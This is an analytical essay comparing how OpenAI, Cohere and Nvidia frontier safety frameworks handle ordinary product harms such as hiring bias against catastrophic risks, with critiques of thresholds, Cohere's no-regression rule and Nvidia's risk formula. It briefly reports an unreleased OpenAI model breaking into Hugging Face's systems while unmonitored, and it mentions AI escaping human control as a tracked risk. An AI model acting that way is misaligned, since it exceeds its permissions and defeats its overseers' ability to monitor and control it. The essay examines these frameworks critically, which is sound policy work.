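# Ordinary product harms in the catastrophic-risk frameworks of enterprise AI developers

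## Ordinary harms, catastrophic risks and the promise made at Seoul

A frontier safety framework is an AI company's policy for finding, measuring and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. Companies began publishing such policies in September 2023. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that each would have one, and four more have since made the same promise. METR, a non-profit that researches the safety of advanced models, lists twelve published frameworks as of December 2025 in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

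Ten of the twelve developers draw on much the same short list of dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control. The exceptions are Cohere and Nvidia. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, wrote about discriminatory output, insecure code and child abuse material. Nvidia, a chipmaker that also releases models, listed unlawful discrimination alongside weapons and cyberattacks. Whether documents like these keep the Seoul promise depends on what the companies promised and why most developers left ordinary product harms out.

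### Two kinds of harm

Suppose an employer uses a language model to rank job applications, and the model marks down people with foreign-sounding names. Some of them lose a job they would otherwise have got, and most never find out why. This is an ordinary product harm, meaning harm from everyday use or petty misuse of an AI product. Privacy breaches, false information and insecure code are other examples. The employer in the hiring case may mean no harm, and the model does not have to be especially capable to cause it.

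A catastrophic risk, which the companies at Seoul called a "severe risk", is a risk of very large harm, such as mass deaths or billions of dollars of damage. For example, a model might coach someone with basic training in biology past the laboratory failures that would otherwise have stopped them from making a dangerous pathogen. The danger comes from the model's uplift, which is how much it improves a person's ability to do something harmful compared with the tools they already have. A model that only repeats information found in any library provides almost no uplift.

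An auditor can count the applicants whom the hiring tool wrongly rejected, and the employer can fix the tool. With pathogens, waiting for the harm to happen first is unacceptable, so a company that worries about them has to rely on forecasts and on tests of what its models can do. Most of a safety framework exists to support this work.

### How a framework works

Most frameworks center on an if-then commitment. If a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, the company must put named safeguards in place before it continues to develop or release the model. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is a good example because one of its models reached the top level in 2026.

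The company starts from a threat model, a plausible path from something the AI can do to a catastrophe. In one such path in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a novice with basic technical training creates a known biological or chemical weapon with a model's help. The company uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it judges the model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 gave them, and OpenAI must then have safeguards ready before release. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can engineer a biological threat from start to finish without a human. At that level the safeguards must also cover development, and OpenAI's rule is to "halt further development"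 until it has specified adequate ones.

OpenAI relies heavily on indirect tests to assess a model's capabilities, since nobody can ethically have novices build pathogens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model in September, reports four tests of laboratory troubleshooting. One consists of 322 questions written by virologists. Thirty-six experts averaged 22.1% on it, and OpenAI set its threshold at 31%, near the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra scored 55.78%. On another test, which used published protocols with planted errors, Astra scored 41.36%, below the threshold of 54%. Astra also refused many questions, as OpenAI had trained it to, and OpenAI counted those refusals as correct answers to avoid underrating the model. With refusals counted this way, Astra passed three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI treated it as High.

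Quiz scores only loosely indicate real uplift. OpenAI chose the cautious reading of them, though it thinks two of the four tests may have become too easy to be informative. It also accepts that laboratory studies with real people could still change its conclusion.

The Critical case came from cybersecurity. During a test in the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Separately, early evidence suggested that Astra might be Critical for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response: a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models meant for release, a hold on the largest planned run, and monitoring that uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1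 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also judged its new safeguards good enough, and released the model two days later with its strongest cyber abilities restricted.

So the company can follow the sequence of threshold, test, delay, safeguard and release even when doing so hurts the company, but the process has weaknesses. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's account that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what that model could do. An if-then commitment has no effect if the company doesn't notice that the condition has been met. OpenAI also has some discretion over how it responds. Smaller-scale work on Astra continued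 under stricter controls, and OpenAI judged its own safeguards. It has also reserved the right to relax them if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, a clause that Fortune (2025) highlighted when the current version of the framework appeared. To use that clause, OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise.

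### What the companies promised

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced on 21 May 2024, are voluntary and consist of eight numbered paragraphs. Under them, each company agrees to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, due in France in early 2025 (archived in AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

Each company promises to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. It also promises to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how it chose them, and give specific examples of situations that would cross them. It may continue developing and deploying a model only if it judges that the risk left after safeguards would stay below the thresholds. If no safeguard can achieve that, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system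 at all". Later paragraphs of the promise cover staffing, accountability and openness towards governments and the public.

Nine of the sixteen original signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) dates Nvidia's addition to the list to 7 February 2025.

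The commitments apply only to frontier AI, defined as very capable general-purpose models or systems that can perform many different tasks and "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This definition matters for companies like Cohere because the standard rises as the most advanced models improve. A model that qualified in May 2024 would be far behind the most advanced models of late 2026, and a company whose best system trails the leaders can argue that the commitments, read literally, do not apply to it. That argument would support publishing no framework, or a very brief one, but it is harder to use it to justify a framework about different harms.

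The companies did not define "severe". At the end of the same summit, 27 countries and the European Union came closer to a definition in a statement of their own. According to the law firm Freshfields, the statement's examples were AI that helps malicious actors acquire chemical or biological weapons and AI that can evade human oversight. The companies did not sign the statement, so it does not establish what they promised, but it is decent evidence of what people at Seoul had in mind.

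The companies' text covers ordinary harms in a list of good practices, separate from the framework. The signatories agree to prioritise research on "societal risks", to help users recognise AI-generated content, and to report which uses of a model are appropriate. This separation suggests that the drafters did not intend the framework to cover everyday harms. A business supplier that wants to include them could cite the provision that risk assessments should take account of the context in which a company develops and deploys its models. A model that sorts invoices inside a bank operates in a different context from a public chatbot.

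The difference in emphasis was already visible at the signing. In the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Inflection AI's co-founder Reid Hoffman called the commitments a step in managing "the most severe risks of advanced AI", and METR's founder Beth Barnes spoke of red lines. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, welcomed a growing focus on "the most pressing concerns" and listed misinformation and disinformation, data security, bias and keeping humans in the loop, an emphasis consistent with the framework Cohere later wrote.

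### Which harms get in

Leading developers need some rule for deciding what belongs in a framework, and OpenAI has published an unusually explicit one. It sets the bar for severe harm at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It then tracks a capability only if the risk passes five tests:

1. Plausible: there is a causal path from frontier AI to a severe harm.
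2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of ability that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: a plausible threat model reaches the scale just given.
4. Net new: nobody could already bring the outcome about at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of actor, using tools that existed without frontier AI.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the damage at once, or no feasible measure can repair it.

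The scenario of a novice using AI to make a pathogen meets the criteria. The path to harm is easy to describe, and the troubleshooting tests measure something close to the skill that novices lack. An epidemic could kill far more than thousands of people. Novices could not make a pathogen with the tools of 2021, and nobody can undo the release once the pathogen spreads.

Bias in a hiring tool can be measured, but OpenAI's measurability test concerns *ability*, and a biased ranking is a matter of behaviour rather than dangerous skill. One employer's tool also falls far short of the severity threshold. But a single model screening applicants for thousands of employers might cause enormous lost income in total, and OpenAI's definition does not say that the damage must come from one event. That scale might also make the harm net new. Employers discriminated long before 2021, but perhaps never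 with one set of prejudices applied across a whole labour market. The tool most clearly fails the last test, because the harm builds up slowly and can be remedied. Employers can retrain or drop the tool, and courts can award compensation.

The rejected applicant's loss still matters. The tests pick out dangers for which waiting and correcting the harm afterwards is a bad plan. Even for that purpose they fall short, because they exclude dangers that nobody has yet modelled or learned to measure. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected to this restriction to specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong.

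Persuasion is a borderline harm that has moved in and out of these frameworks. OpenAI stopped tracking it in April 2025, saying it did not meet the criteria, and left political manipulation to usage rules and the monitoring of misuse. Google DeepMind includes harmful manipulation in its framework. OpenAI (2026) returned to the subject in May 2026, when it announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers cyberattacks, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and its severe harms include a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. It does not cover bias or privacy, even at that much lower threshold.

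The Preparedness Framework's coverage had not changed by Astra's release in September 2026. OpenAI still rated the model in three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It had said in August that it would revise the framework, but the changes it described concerned monitoring, alignment and containment. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI dated 28 September, says the company was still working on a way to codify its new training practices.

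OpenAI deals with everyday harms outside its catastrophic-risk framework. It treats preventing bias as part of its product research. Its information security and privacy programme, which is aligned with international standards, covers customer data, and the company filters training data to reduce personal information. The Astra system card has chapters on false statements and health, and a section on users under 18, all separate from the chapter on preparedness. The threat models that METR lists for Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks also do not include bias or privacy.

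OpenAI says it sets a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. A company that disagrees can either add ordinary harms to its framework alongside catastrophic ones or replace the catastrophic ones with them. If it adds them, the pathogen keeps its threshold and its halt, and discrimination gets a separate entry. The concerns are then whether catastrophic risks still get enough attention and whether one scale can sensibly cover both kinds of harm. If it replaces them, no threshold for the pathogen remains to trigger the promise to stop. Replacement therefore needs a much stronger defence, namely that the company's models could not give the novice any serious help in the first place. For Cohere and Nvidia, the question is whether each company added ordinary harms or substituted them for catastrophic ones.

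## Cohere's framework and its reasons for leaving out catastrophic risks

Cohere's framework mostly covers ordinary risks in place of catastrophic ones. Version 1.0 of the *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* (Cohere, 2025), published in February 2025, has no threshold for biological weapons, nuclear weapons, or AI that acts on its own, and Cohere explains why in the text. The entry on malware comes closest to the dangers that most developers track.

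In its launch post, Cohere (2025) presented the framework as part of several industry commitments, including those made at Seoul, and promised to update it, but it doesn't seem to have done so. In December 2026 Cohere still described version 1.0 on its website as the first published version, and it lists no newer one among its legal terms and policies.

Cohere's customers include banks, manufacturers, healthcare providers and public agencies, which use its models to summarise documents, search company records and run customer support. Many choose private deployment, running the models on their own servers or private cloud, where Cohere has no access to their data. Cohere bases most of its reasoning about risk on who uses its models and where.

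### From capabilities to harms

Cohere begins with "model capabilities", which covers the tasks that language models do well and their limitations, such as training data that under-represents some groups or reflects outdated attitudes. OpenAI uses "capabilities" to mean potentially dangerous skills. Cohere then concentrates on risks with "a high likelihood of occurring" given models' strengths and limitations. It therefore filters risks by likelihood before considering their severity, which disadvantages rare but enormous harms.

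The remaining risks are malicious use and harmful output in ordinary use. Separately, Cohere looks for ways someone could attack the systems around a model, such as by tampering with its training data or stealing it. It draws on public catalogues of AI vulnerabilities and its own study of how customers use its products.

The last step is to judge the likelihood and severity of each possible harm "in context", meaning in the enterprise setting where customers use the model. Cohere gives four worked examples:

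| Harm | Example of use | Intent | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory outcome | Summarising résumés for managers who are hiring | Unintentional | High | High: a person may lose a job, and at scale whole groups suffer |
| Insecure code | Writing code for developers who manage company data | Unintentional | Medium to high | Medium to high, depending on the flaw and the data |
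| Child sexual exploitation and abuse | Asking a writing assistant for stories that contain abuse | Malicious | Low | Very high |
| Malware | Asking for code that could spread malware in a cybercrime | Malicious | Low | High to very high |

Only the résumé example gets a high rating on both scales. Cohere bases the likelihood rating on a large body of research and counts harm to groups as well as to the individual applicant.

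In *Unpacking AI safety for enterprises* (2023), Cohere's head of AI safety, Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant, and her colleague Maximilian Mozes argue that context should matter because the same kind of error does different damage in different products. A résumé screener does more harm by rejecting a qualified candidate than by letting a weak one through to an interview. In content moderation, the dangerous mistake is wrongly censoring people, because moderation systems have done this disproportionately to minorities. A developer therefore can't rank a model's errors without knowing what the model is for. The paper also points out that some biases show up only across many outputs. Each summary of a woman's résumé might look fine, even though women's summaries are slightly worse on average than men's.

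Cohere tested Command A, a large model from 2025, for bias in summarising résumés. The company's researchers changed the race or gender of the person on a résumé, had the model summarise it again, and compared the summaries on measures such as reading ease and how favourably they portrayed the candidate. They found meaningful differences in about 1% of the checks for race and none for gender, according to the technical report *Command A* (2025). The test covers only the summaries, and the researchers note that fairness in a hiring pipeline depends mostly on an earlier stage, when software retrieves the résumés.

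Cohere's rules for customers don't fit well with the table. Its *Usage Policy* forbids automated decisions about individuals in fields such as employment, but it says that "backoffice uses" are not high-risk and gives document summarisation as its first example. In the résumé example a manager still makes the decision, so the policy and the framework don't strictly conflict. But a customer who read only the policy could easily conclude that résumé summaries are safe. Cohere's *Command R and Command R+ Model Card*, an older document, warns more directly that using model output in systems that rank CVs can be dangerous because of known biases.

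Cohere doesn't explain how the two ratings combine. The table doesn't show whether abuse material (low likelihood, very high severity) should get more attention than insecure code, or what pair of ratings would stop a release.

### Why Cohere rates malicious use as unlikely

Cohere justifies both low ratings on the grounds that enterprises typically control what their staff may do with company tools. This is plausible, within limits, because an employee who asks the office writing assistant for abuse stories is taking a big risk and has easier places to ask. Cohere also acknowledges that the same models would have a different risk profile in a consumer chatbot.

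Cohere offers no figures on how often its customers' staff misuse its models, and it would struggle to collect them. In the documentation for Command A+, a newer model, Cohere says that most customers run its models in their own environments, where Cohere cannot see what they type. It watches for abuse and cuts off offenders where it can see how people use a model, and relies on customers to monitor use elsewhere.

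Some people who use Cohere's models don't work for its customers. Cohere's usage policy has rules for chatbots and other public-facing products that customers build on the models. A bank can restrict what its support chatbot will discuss, but it can't discipline a member of the public who tries to get around the restriction.

Open weights are a bigger problem for the low ratings. When a developer releases a model's trained parameters for download, it can no longer control or monitor how people use them. Cohere released Command A+ this way in May 2026, advertising "complete control over deployment" for users (Cohere, 2026). The most compressed version, Cohere Labs' *command-a-plus-05-2026-w4a4*, had 86,408 downloads in a month, according to its download page. It runs on one or two data-centre chips, which almost anyone can rent. Someone who downloads it has no employer supervising their use.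 The usage policy may not bind them either, since Cohere's documentation mentions the policy for its own deployments and only the permissive Apache 2.0 licence for the open weights.

*Command A* acknowledges that Cohere's researchers "lack control" of the deployment context when someone uses a model entirely outside Cohere, and says they train basic protections into the model for that reason. But the framework's table has no entry for open weights. Its low ratings are for misuse by employees at work, and Cohere has not rated misuse by anyone else.

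### Security controls and Safety Modes

Much of the framework is about information security, as one would expect given Cohere's customers. Cohere uses multifactor authentication and limits each employee's access by role, with the tightest limits on the weights of unreleased models. It aligns its programme with SOC 2 Type II, a standard under which outside auditors check that a company's controls work over a period of time. Before a significant release, an independent firm tries to break into the containers, the software packages in which customers receive the models. Cohere's *Secure and responsible AI for Europe* (2025) also lists certification under ISO 27001 and 42001, the international standards for managing information security and AI.

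These controls would also matter for catastrophic risk, because a thief who stole a dangerous model could remove its safeguards. They don't serve that purpose for models whose weights Cohere publishes.

To limit harmful output, Cohere cleans and rebalances its training data and has testers try to provoke bad behaviour. It also counts excessive refusal as a possible harm. For example, a model that refuses to summarise non-English résumés more often than English ones discriminates, even if its refusals seem cautious.

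Cohere also gives customers a control called Safety Modes. Each mode is an instruction that Cohere adds to the model's prompt. Cohere's *Safety Modes* gives the example of a request to describe in gory detail how people died of the plague, which the model answers in contextual mode, the default, and declines in strict mode. Contextual mode allows the model to discuss violence, hate, sex and misinformation as long as the content couldn't lead to harm. Strict mode also rules out instructions for "regulated, controlled or illegal activities", which presumably include help with a weapon. Protection against child abuse material stays on in both modes, and only users of older models can turn the modes off.

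Cohere applies contextual mode, whatever the customer selected, when a model uses tools or works with documents that the customer supplies through a dedicated setting. Enterprises buy these models in large part to search company files and act on the results, so strict mode is unavailable for much of their work. Cohere also warns that it has not optimised the modes for its Command A Reasoning model when reasoning is switched on.

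Cohere also trains protections into the model itself, beneath the modes. *Command A* lists five areas that they cover: violence and hate, misinformation, self-harm, child sexual exploitation and abuse, and sexual content. Weapons and cyberattacks are not on the list. The usage policy forbids both, which gives Cohere grounds to cut off a customer, but the policy can't make the model refuse a request.

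### Cohere's case against catastrophic thresholds

Cohere describes other developers' thresholds for dangerous abilities accurately enough, and it agrees that considering future risks is important. But it regards the studies of whether these abilities will arise and cause real harm as immature and not very transparent, often lacking a clear threat model or well-developed methods.

Cohere uses biology as its example. It complains that researchers in this area study whether a model helps someone find information but not the remaining steps that lead to actual harm, and that they haven't methodically measured models against alternatives such as an internet search. Cohere concludes that it should concentrate on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today".

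Both complaints have some merit. A novice with perfect instructions still has to obtain materials and do delicate laboratory work, and nobody can judge uplift without comparing a model with the tools people already have.

Cohere held this view well before Seoul. In its written submission to American senators, *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), the company called the stoking of existential fear "a distraction" from the "very real risks" of AI. It named bias, misinformation and the protection of sensitive data among the challenges that needed attention, and suggested that the distraction was convenient for incumbents. Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, made a similar case in a May 2026 interview with the news agency AFP, published in The Star as *Canada's Cohere embraces 'low drama' amid AI giant tumult* (2026). She complains that some people have made the public scared of AI instead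 of helping it understand the real risks, which for her include job disruption, data privacy and infrastructure security. The company's slogan is "ROI over AGI", meaning return on investment before artificial general intelligence, the hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence.

Cohere argues, roughly, that time spent on speculative dangers is taken away from work on discrimination and personal data, where banks and hospitals already have legal duties. On this view, researchers have documented the harms in both areas, and Cohere can test for them and fix what it finds. Cohere also holds that a supplier that knows how its customers use its models should set its priorities accordingly.

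Cohere's argument is a good case for taking ordinary harms seriously, but a much weaker one for having no catastrophic thresholds. If the research is immature, the danger could be either smaller or larger than other developers fear. Doubts about the methods are a reason to build better tests, which Cohere says the field needs, and perhaps to set provisional thresholds in the meantime.

The phrase "known, measurable, or observable" also covers more risks than Cohere seems to want. Because of the "or", a risk that is only measurable should qualify. OpenAI showed with GPT-6 Astra that the ability to troubleshoot laboratory work can be measured, although the link between test scores and real attacks remains uncertain. In practice, Cohere appears to want evidence of the harm itself, which for an engineered pathogen would mean an outbreak.

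Cohere doesn't use the stronger defence, which would be to show with published tests that its models are too weak to be dangerous. Perhaps it was reluctant to do so after telling senators that it was "at the forefront" of generative AI and a competitor of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Instead it argues that the research is immature, which has nothing to do with how capable its models are. If immature research justifies leaving out biological thresholds, it justifies leaving them out even for the most capable model in the world, and will continue to do so as Cohere's own models improve.

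### The no-regression rule

Cohere considers a model safe and secure to launch when tests show "no significant regressions" compared with the versions it has already launched. It calls this rule its "bright line" and uses it in place of capability thresholds. If a test shows a regression, Cohere investigates and mitigates it before release.

This is sensible for ordinary harms. A customer who has built a résumé tool on one model wants to know that the next one won't be more biased. But a relative standard allows a new model to keep the last one's faults. Cohere's researchers gave several models prompts that might draw out unsafe content, with no safety instruction. *Command A* reports that on the prompts about child sexual exploitation, an earlier large model, Command R+ Refresh, responded safely 45.9% of the time and Command A 87.5%. The rule didn't require such a big improvement, since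 a new model that responded safely to 46% of those prompts would also have passed.

Cohere doesn't define "significant" either. On a public test of over-refusal, Command A wrongly refused 1.1% of harmless prompts, against 4.8% for Command R+ Refresh. On Cohere's internal test, Command A did worse than the older model, at 7.1% against 5.3%. Cohere had to use judgement in deciding to release Command A, and the decision may well have been right.

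A more serious problem is that the rule can let a model ship even though its dangerous skills have grown. To take an invented example, suppose Cohere's current model scores 20% on the virology troubleshooting questions that OpenAI uses, and its successor scores 50%. Both fail 1% of the résumé checks, write equally secure code and refuse the same requests for abuse material. Even if Cohere's staff ran the virology test, they would find a higher score, which isn't a regression, so the new model could ship.

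Under OpenAI's framework, the same jump would carry the model past the 31% threshold and count towards a High rating. If the successor's score had instead fallen from 20% to 10%, and Cohere counted the virology test among its measures of performance, the drop would be a regression. Cohere's staff would then have to investigate and repair it, even though that would mean restoring a dangerous skill.

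Cohere could still catch the problem. The executive who approves the release could hold the model back on general grounds, or a safety test that included requests for help with pathogens could show a regression if the new model refused fewer of them. But weapons are not among Cohere's five core safety areas, and the framework contains no instruction to check for this problem.

Cohere's *Introducing Command A+* (2026) reports that Command A+ scored 25% on Terminal-Bench Hard, a test of agentic coding, up from 3% for Command A Reasoning. Customers want better coding, but some of the same skill is useful to attackers. Under the no-regression rule, the higher score counts only as an improvement.

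Outsiders also can't easily check whether Command A+ met the rule on ordinary harms. Cohere says in the framework that it tests new versions on benchmarks such as BOLD, a set of nearly 24,000 prompts that probe for bias, and publishes the results. It did both for the Command R models, but the launch post, documentation page and download page for Command A+ contain no safety results. Cohere may have run the tests without publishing the results.

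Even a full set of results would have limits. Goldfarb-Tarrant and Mozes wrote in their essay for Cohere that checks on a model don't yet reliably predict the harm a finished product will do, because so much depends on how a customer adapts the model. The launch rule consists mainly of such checks. Cohere partly makes up for this by helping customers run further tests on their own products.

### Who decides

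Cohere's chief executive delegates the final decision on whether a product is safe and ready to the Chief Scientist. The evidence comes from a last round of performance and safety tests. Naming one technically qualified person makes it clear who is responsible. But the modelling organisation, which works on the models, also runs the final tests, and the framework gives nobody outside this chain the power to block a release. The decision also comes at the end of the process, and Cohere makes no provision for stopping the development of a model that looks too dangerous, although the Seoul promise covers development as well as deployment.

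Independent firms carry out Cohere's security tests, and Cohere says that bodies such as NIST, the American standards agency, and Humane Intelligence may take part in its attempts to provoke bad behaviour from its models. Customers can add their own requirements before they launch a product. Since 2025, Cohere has also accepted some outside expectations by signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (Cohere, 2026).

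Cohere ends the framework by thanking researchers at the Centre for Democracy and Technology and the Ada Lovelace Institute, two organisations that study technology policy, for their feedback on it. It does not say what they advised or whether any of them objected to leaving out catastrophic risks.

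## Nvidia's risk assessment and its single scale for all harms

Nvidia kept most of the catastrophic risks that Cohere left out and put ordinary harms beside them. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, name four hazards that a frontier model might present:

- cyber offence, such as using AI to find or exploit weaknesses in computer systems
- CBRN, meaning AI that helps someone develop and use weapons of mass destruction
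- persuasion and manipulation, which includes influence operations and disinformation
- at-scale discrimination, meaning bias and unlawful discrimination

AI systems that escape human control are not on the list, although Nvidia does treat a model's autonomy as a source of risk.

Nvidia makes AI models for shops, hospitals, cars and robots, and it wanted one process to cover them all. The version of its framework that applies from August 2025 has two stages. During design, a preliminary assessment sorts each model into one of five levels. A detailed assessment then scores each of the model's hazards with the same formula, whether the hazard is a biased ranking or a weapon.

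### Five levels of model

The preliminary assessment considers what a model is for, what it can do and how independently it acts. Each of these gets a rating from MR1 to MR5 (MR stands for "model risk"), and the highest of the three becomes the model's level. Nvidia gives these examples, and notes that the list is not exhaustive:

| | MR1 | MR2 | MR3 | MR4 | MR5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Retail, entertainment, no intended industry | Manufacturing, finance, education, agriculture | Healthcare, robotics, transport, politics | Defence and security | (none given) |
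| Capabilities | Object detection, clustering, recommendations, translation | Text generation, image or speech synthesis, visual reasoning | Molecule discovery, image manipulation | Biometric identification, a wide variety of distinct capabilities | A wide variety of undefined capabilities |
| Autonomy | Answers requests through an interface | Deterministic agent | Non-deterministic agent | Autonomous agent with human oversight | Autonomous agent that needs no user approval |

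For example, a model that recognises objects is MR1 if a shop uses it to monitor stock. The same kind of model is MR3 if a hospital uses it to detect surgical instruments, because a mistake could injure a patient. If the shop's model could act without anyone's approval, it would be MR5.

The level determines what engineers must document and who, if anyone, must approve the model. At MR1 and MR2, engineers only document their test results. At MR3 they also document their safeguards, and the records are reviewed periodically. An MR4 model needs a completed detailed assessment and approval from the business unit's leader. At MR5 the approval must come from an independent committee, and Nvidia gives its own AI ethics committee as an example. "Independent" seems to mean independent of the product team rather than of the company.

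Engineers can't lower a model's risk level with ordinary safeguards. A self-driving car's perception software stays at MR3 even if it perceives the road perfectly. But they can lower the level by restricting how people use the model. If they test an MR5 model under well-defined conditions and then use technical controls to confine it to those conditions, it drops to MR4, and a business leader approves it instead of the committee. This seems reasonable for a model sealed inside a machine, but it is harder to justify for one that anybody can download and modify.

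Molecule discovery is the strangest entry in the table. A model that proposes molecules for medicines might also propose poisons, and Nvidia recognizes this, since it suggests testing whether models can generate toxic compounds. Yet it rates molecule discovery MR3, a level that doesn't require a completed detailed assessment or anyone's approval. Biometric identification, which mostly raises worries about privacy and discrimination, is a level higher and needs a business leader's approval. This is probably because the capabilities row mainly tracks how open-ended a model is, and a chemistry model does one well-defined job. Open-endedness is a good guide to how unpredictable a model will be, but a predictable model can still be very dangerous in its field.

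The levels can miss ordinary harms too. The intended uses don't include hiring. Going by the published examples, a text model that summarises résumés would be MR2 if it had no intended industry and only answered requests. Its engineers would then record some test results and release it. Nvidia may well have a fuller internal list that puts hiring tools higher.

### The formula

In the detailed assessment, engineers describe what the product is for, the conditions it should work in and the people it affects. They look for hazards with the help of a repository that Nvidia compiled from incident databases, market data and consultation. Then they score each hazard, choose safeguards and score it again to estimate the residual risk. The formula is:

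risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Nvidia calls the three factors likelihood, severity and observability, and assigns points as follows:

| Term | Points |
|---|---|
| Frequency | Very low probability 1, low 2, medium 3, high 4 |
| Duration | Transient 0.5, intermittent 1, permanent 2 |
| Speed of onset | Gradual 0.5, rapid 1, instantaneous 2 |
| Detectability | Easily detectable 0.5, hard to detect 1, latent fault 2 |
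| Predictability | Localised 0.5, uniform 1, random 2 |

The lowest possible score is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 and the highest is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

Engineers in many industries multiply ratings in roughly this way. In the best-known method, failure mode and effects analysis, they rate how often a part fails, how easily they would notice, and how bad the consequences would be. Nvidia's version doesn't rate how bad the consequences would be. Its "severity" covers only how long a harm lasts and how fast it arrives. The death of one patient and the deaths of a million people are both permanent, so both get 2 points for duration. Engineers must describe who is affected, but the method assigns no points for this. Even at-scale discrimination scores the same for ten applicants as for ten million, unless the larger number leads someone to choose a higher frequency.

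Nvidia's severity factor is similar to the last of OpenAI's five tests, whether a harm is instantaneous or irremediable. But OpenAI also sets a minimum scale of harm, and Nvidia has no equivalent.

The consequences are easy to see with some numbers. The cases and ratings below are invented for illustration, and only the point values are Nvidia's:

| Invented case | Frequency | Duration + onset | Detectability + predictability | Score |
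|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model helps someone start a pandemic | 1 | 2 + 2 | 2 + 2 | 16 |
| A hiring tool often ranks applicants unfairly | 4 | 1 + 1 | 2 + 1 | 24 |
| A chatbot often gives a garbled reply, which the user notices and fixes by asking again | 4 | 0.5 + 2 | 0.5 + 2 | 25 |

The pandemic scores the maximum on everything except frequency, so its score of 16 is the highest that any hazard of very low probability can get, however deadly. The biased ranking and a glitch that delays the user by a few seconds both score higher.

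Different ratings could change the ranking. If the hiring tool's bias built up gradually, its score would fall from 24 to 18, still above the pandemic's 16. If instead auditors could find the bias with some effort, making it "hard to detect" rather than "latent", its score would fall to 16, a tie. Rating the pandemic's probability "low" instead of "very low" would double its score to 32 and put it first. Nvidia gives no numerical cutoffs between categories, so two careful engineers who agree on the facts could still rank the two harms in opposite orders.

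The scale favors rare hazards in one respect, because a weekly event gets only four times as many frequency points as one that might happen once in ten thousand years. An insurer would make that gap far larger, but would also multiply by the size of the loss, which the scale leaves out. The narrow gap doesn't make up for that omission. A one-in-10,000 chance each year of killing a million people averages 100 deaths a year, and no number of garbled replies would do as much harm.

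Simkin and colleagues write that people perceive risk differently, so the exact number for each risk "does not provide much insight", and the relative level across models and types of risk is more useful. That's a fair warning about false precision, but in the table above the formula gets the relative levels wrong. The five levels provide some protection, since an MR5 model goes to the committee whatever its scores. The committee's members can presumably distinguish a pandemic from a glitch, though they would have to overrule the formula to do so.

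### The worked example that doesn't work

Nvidia illustrates its method with a model that can spread disinformation. An adversarial prompt triggers the hazard, which scores 49 before safeguards and 5 after.

The formula can't produce 49. Each of the two sums in brackets can only equal 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 or 4. With a frequency of 3, the highest possible score is 3 × 4 × 4 = 48. With a frequency of 4, the two sums would have to multiply to 12.25, but the largest products available are 16 and 12, which give scores of 64 and 48. Nothing lies between those two scores. (49 does equal 4 × 3.5 × 3.5, so an earlier draft of the scale may have had a rating worth 1.5 points. Or someone may just have typed a plausible number into a template.)

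This error is small and would hardly matter if the rest of the example were convincing. Nvidia lists three safeguards to explain the fall to 5: blocking toxic prompts, which reduces frequency; limiting how fast users can send requests, which slows the onset; and an invisible watermark, which makes the output easier to detect. None of them affects duration or predictability. If the hazard starts at 48, the nearest score the formula allows, and only those three terms can change, the score can reach 5 only if frequency falls from 4 to 1. For example, 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 1) could become 1 × (2 + 0.5) × (1 + 1).

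So the prompt filter has to turn a highly probable hazard into a very improbable one. That might be achievable against ordinary users, but it's very optimistic against a propagandist who rewrites the prompt until something gets through, and Nvidia gives no evidence for it. The filter and the rate limit also normally run on the server that hosts the model, so someone who downloads the weights can leave both out. Simkin and colleagues acknowledge "fewer opportunities to mitigate potential risks" with a downloadable model, but the example has no separate score for one.

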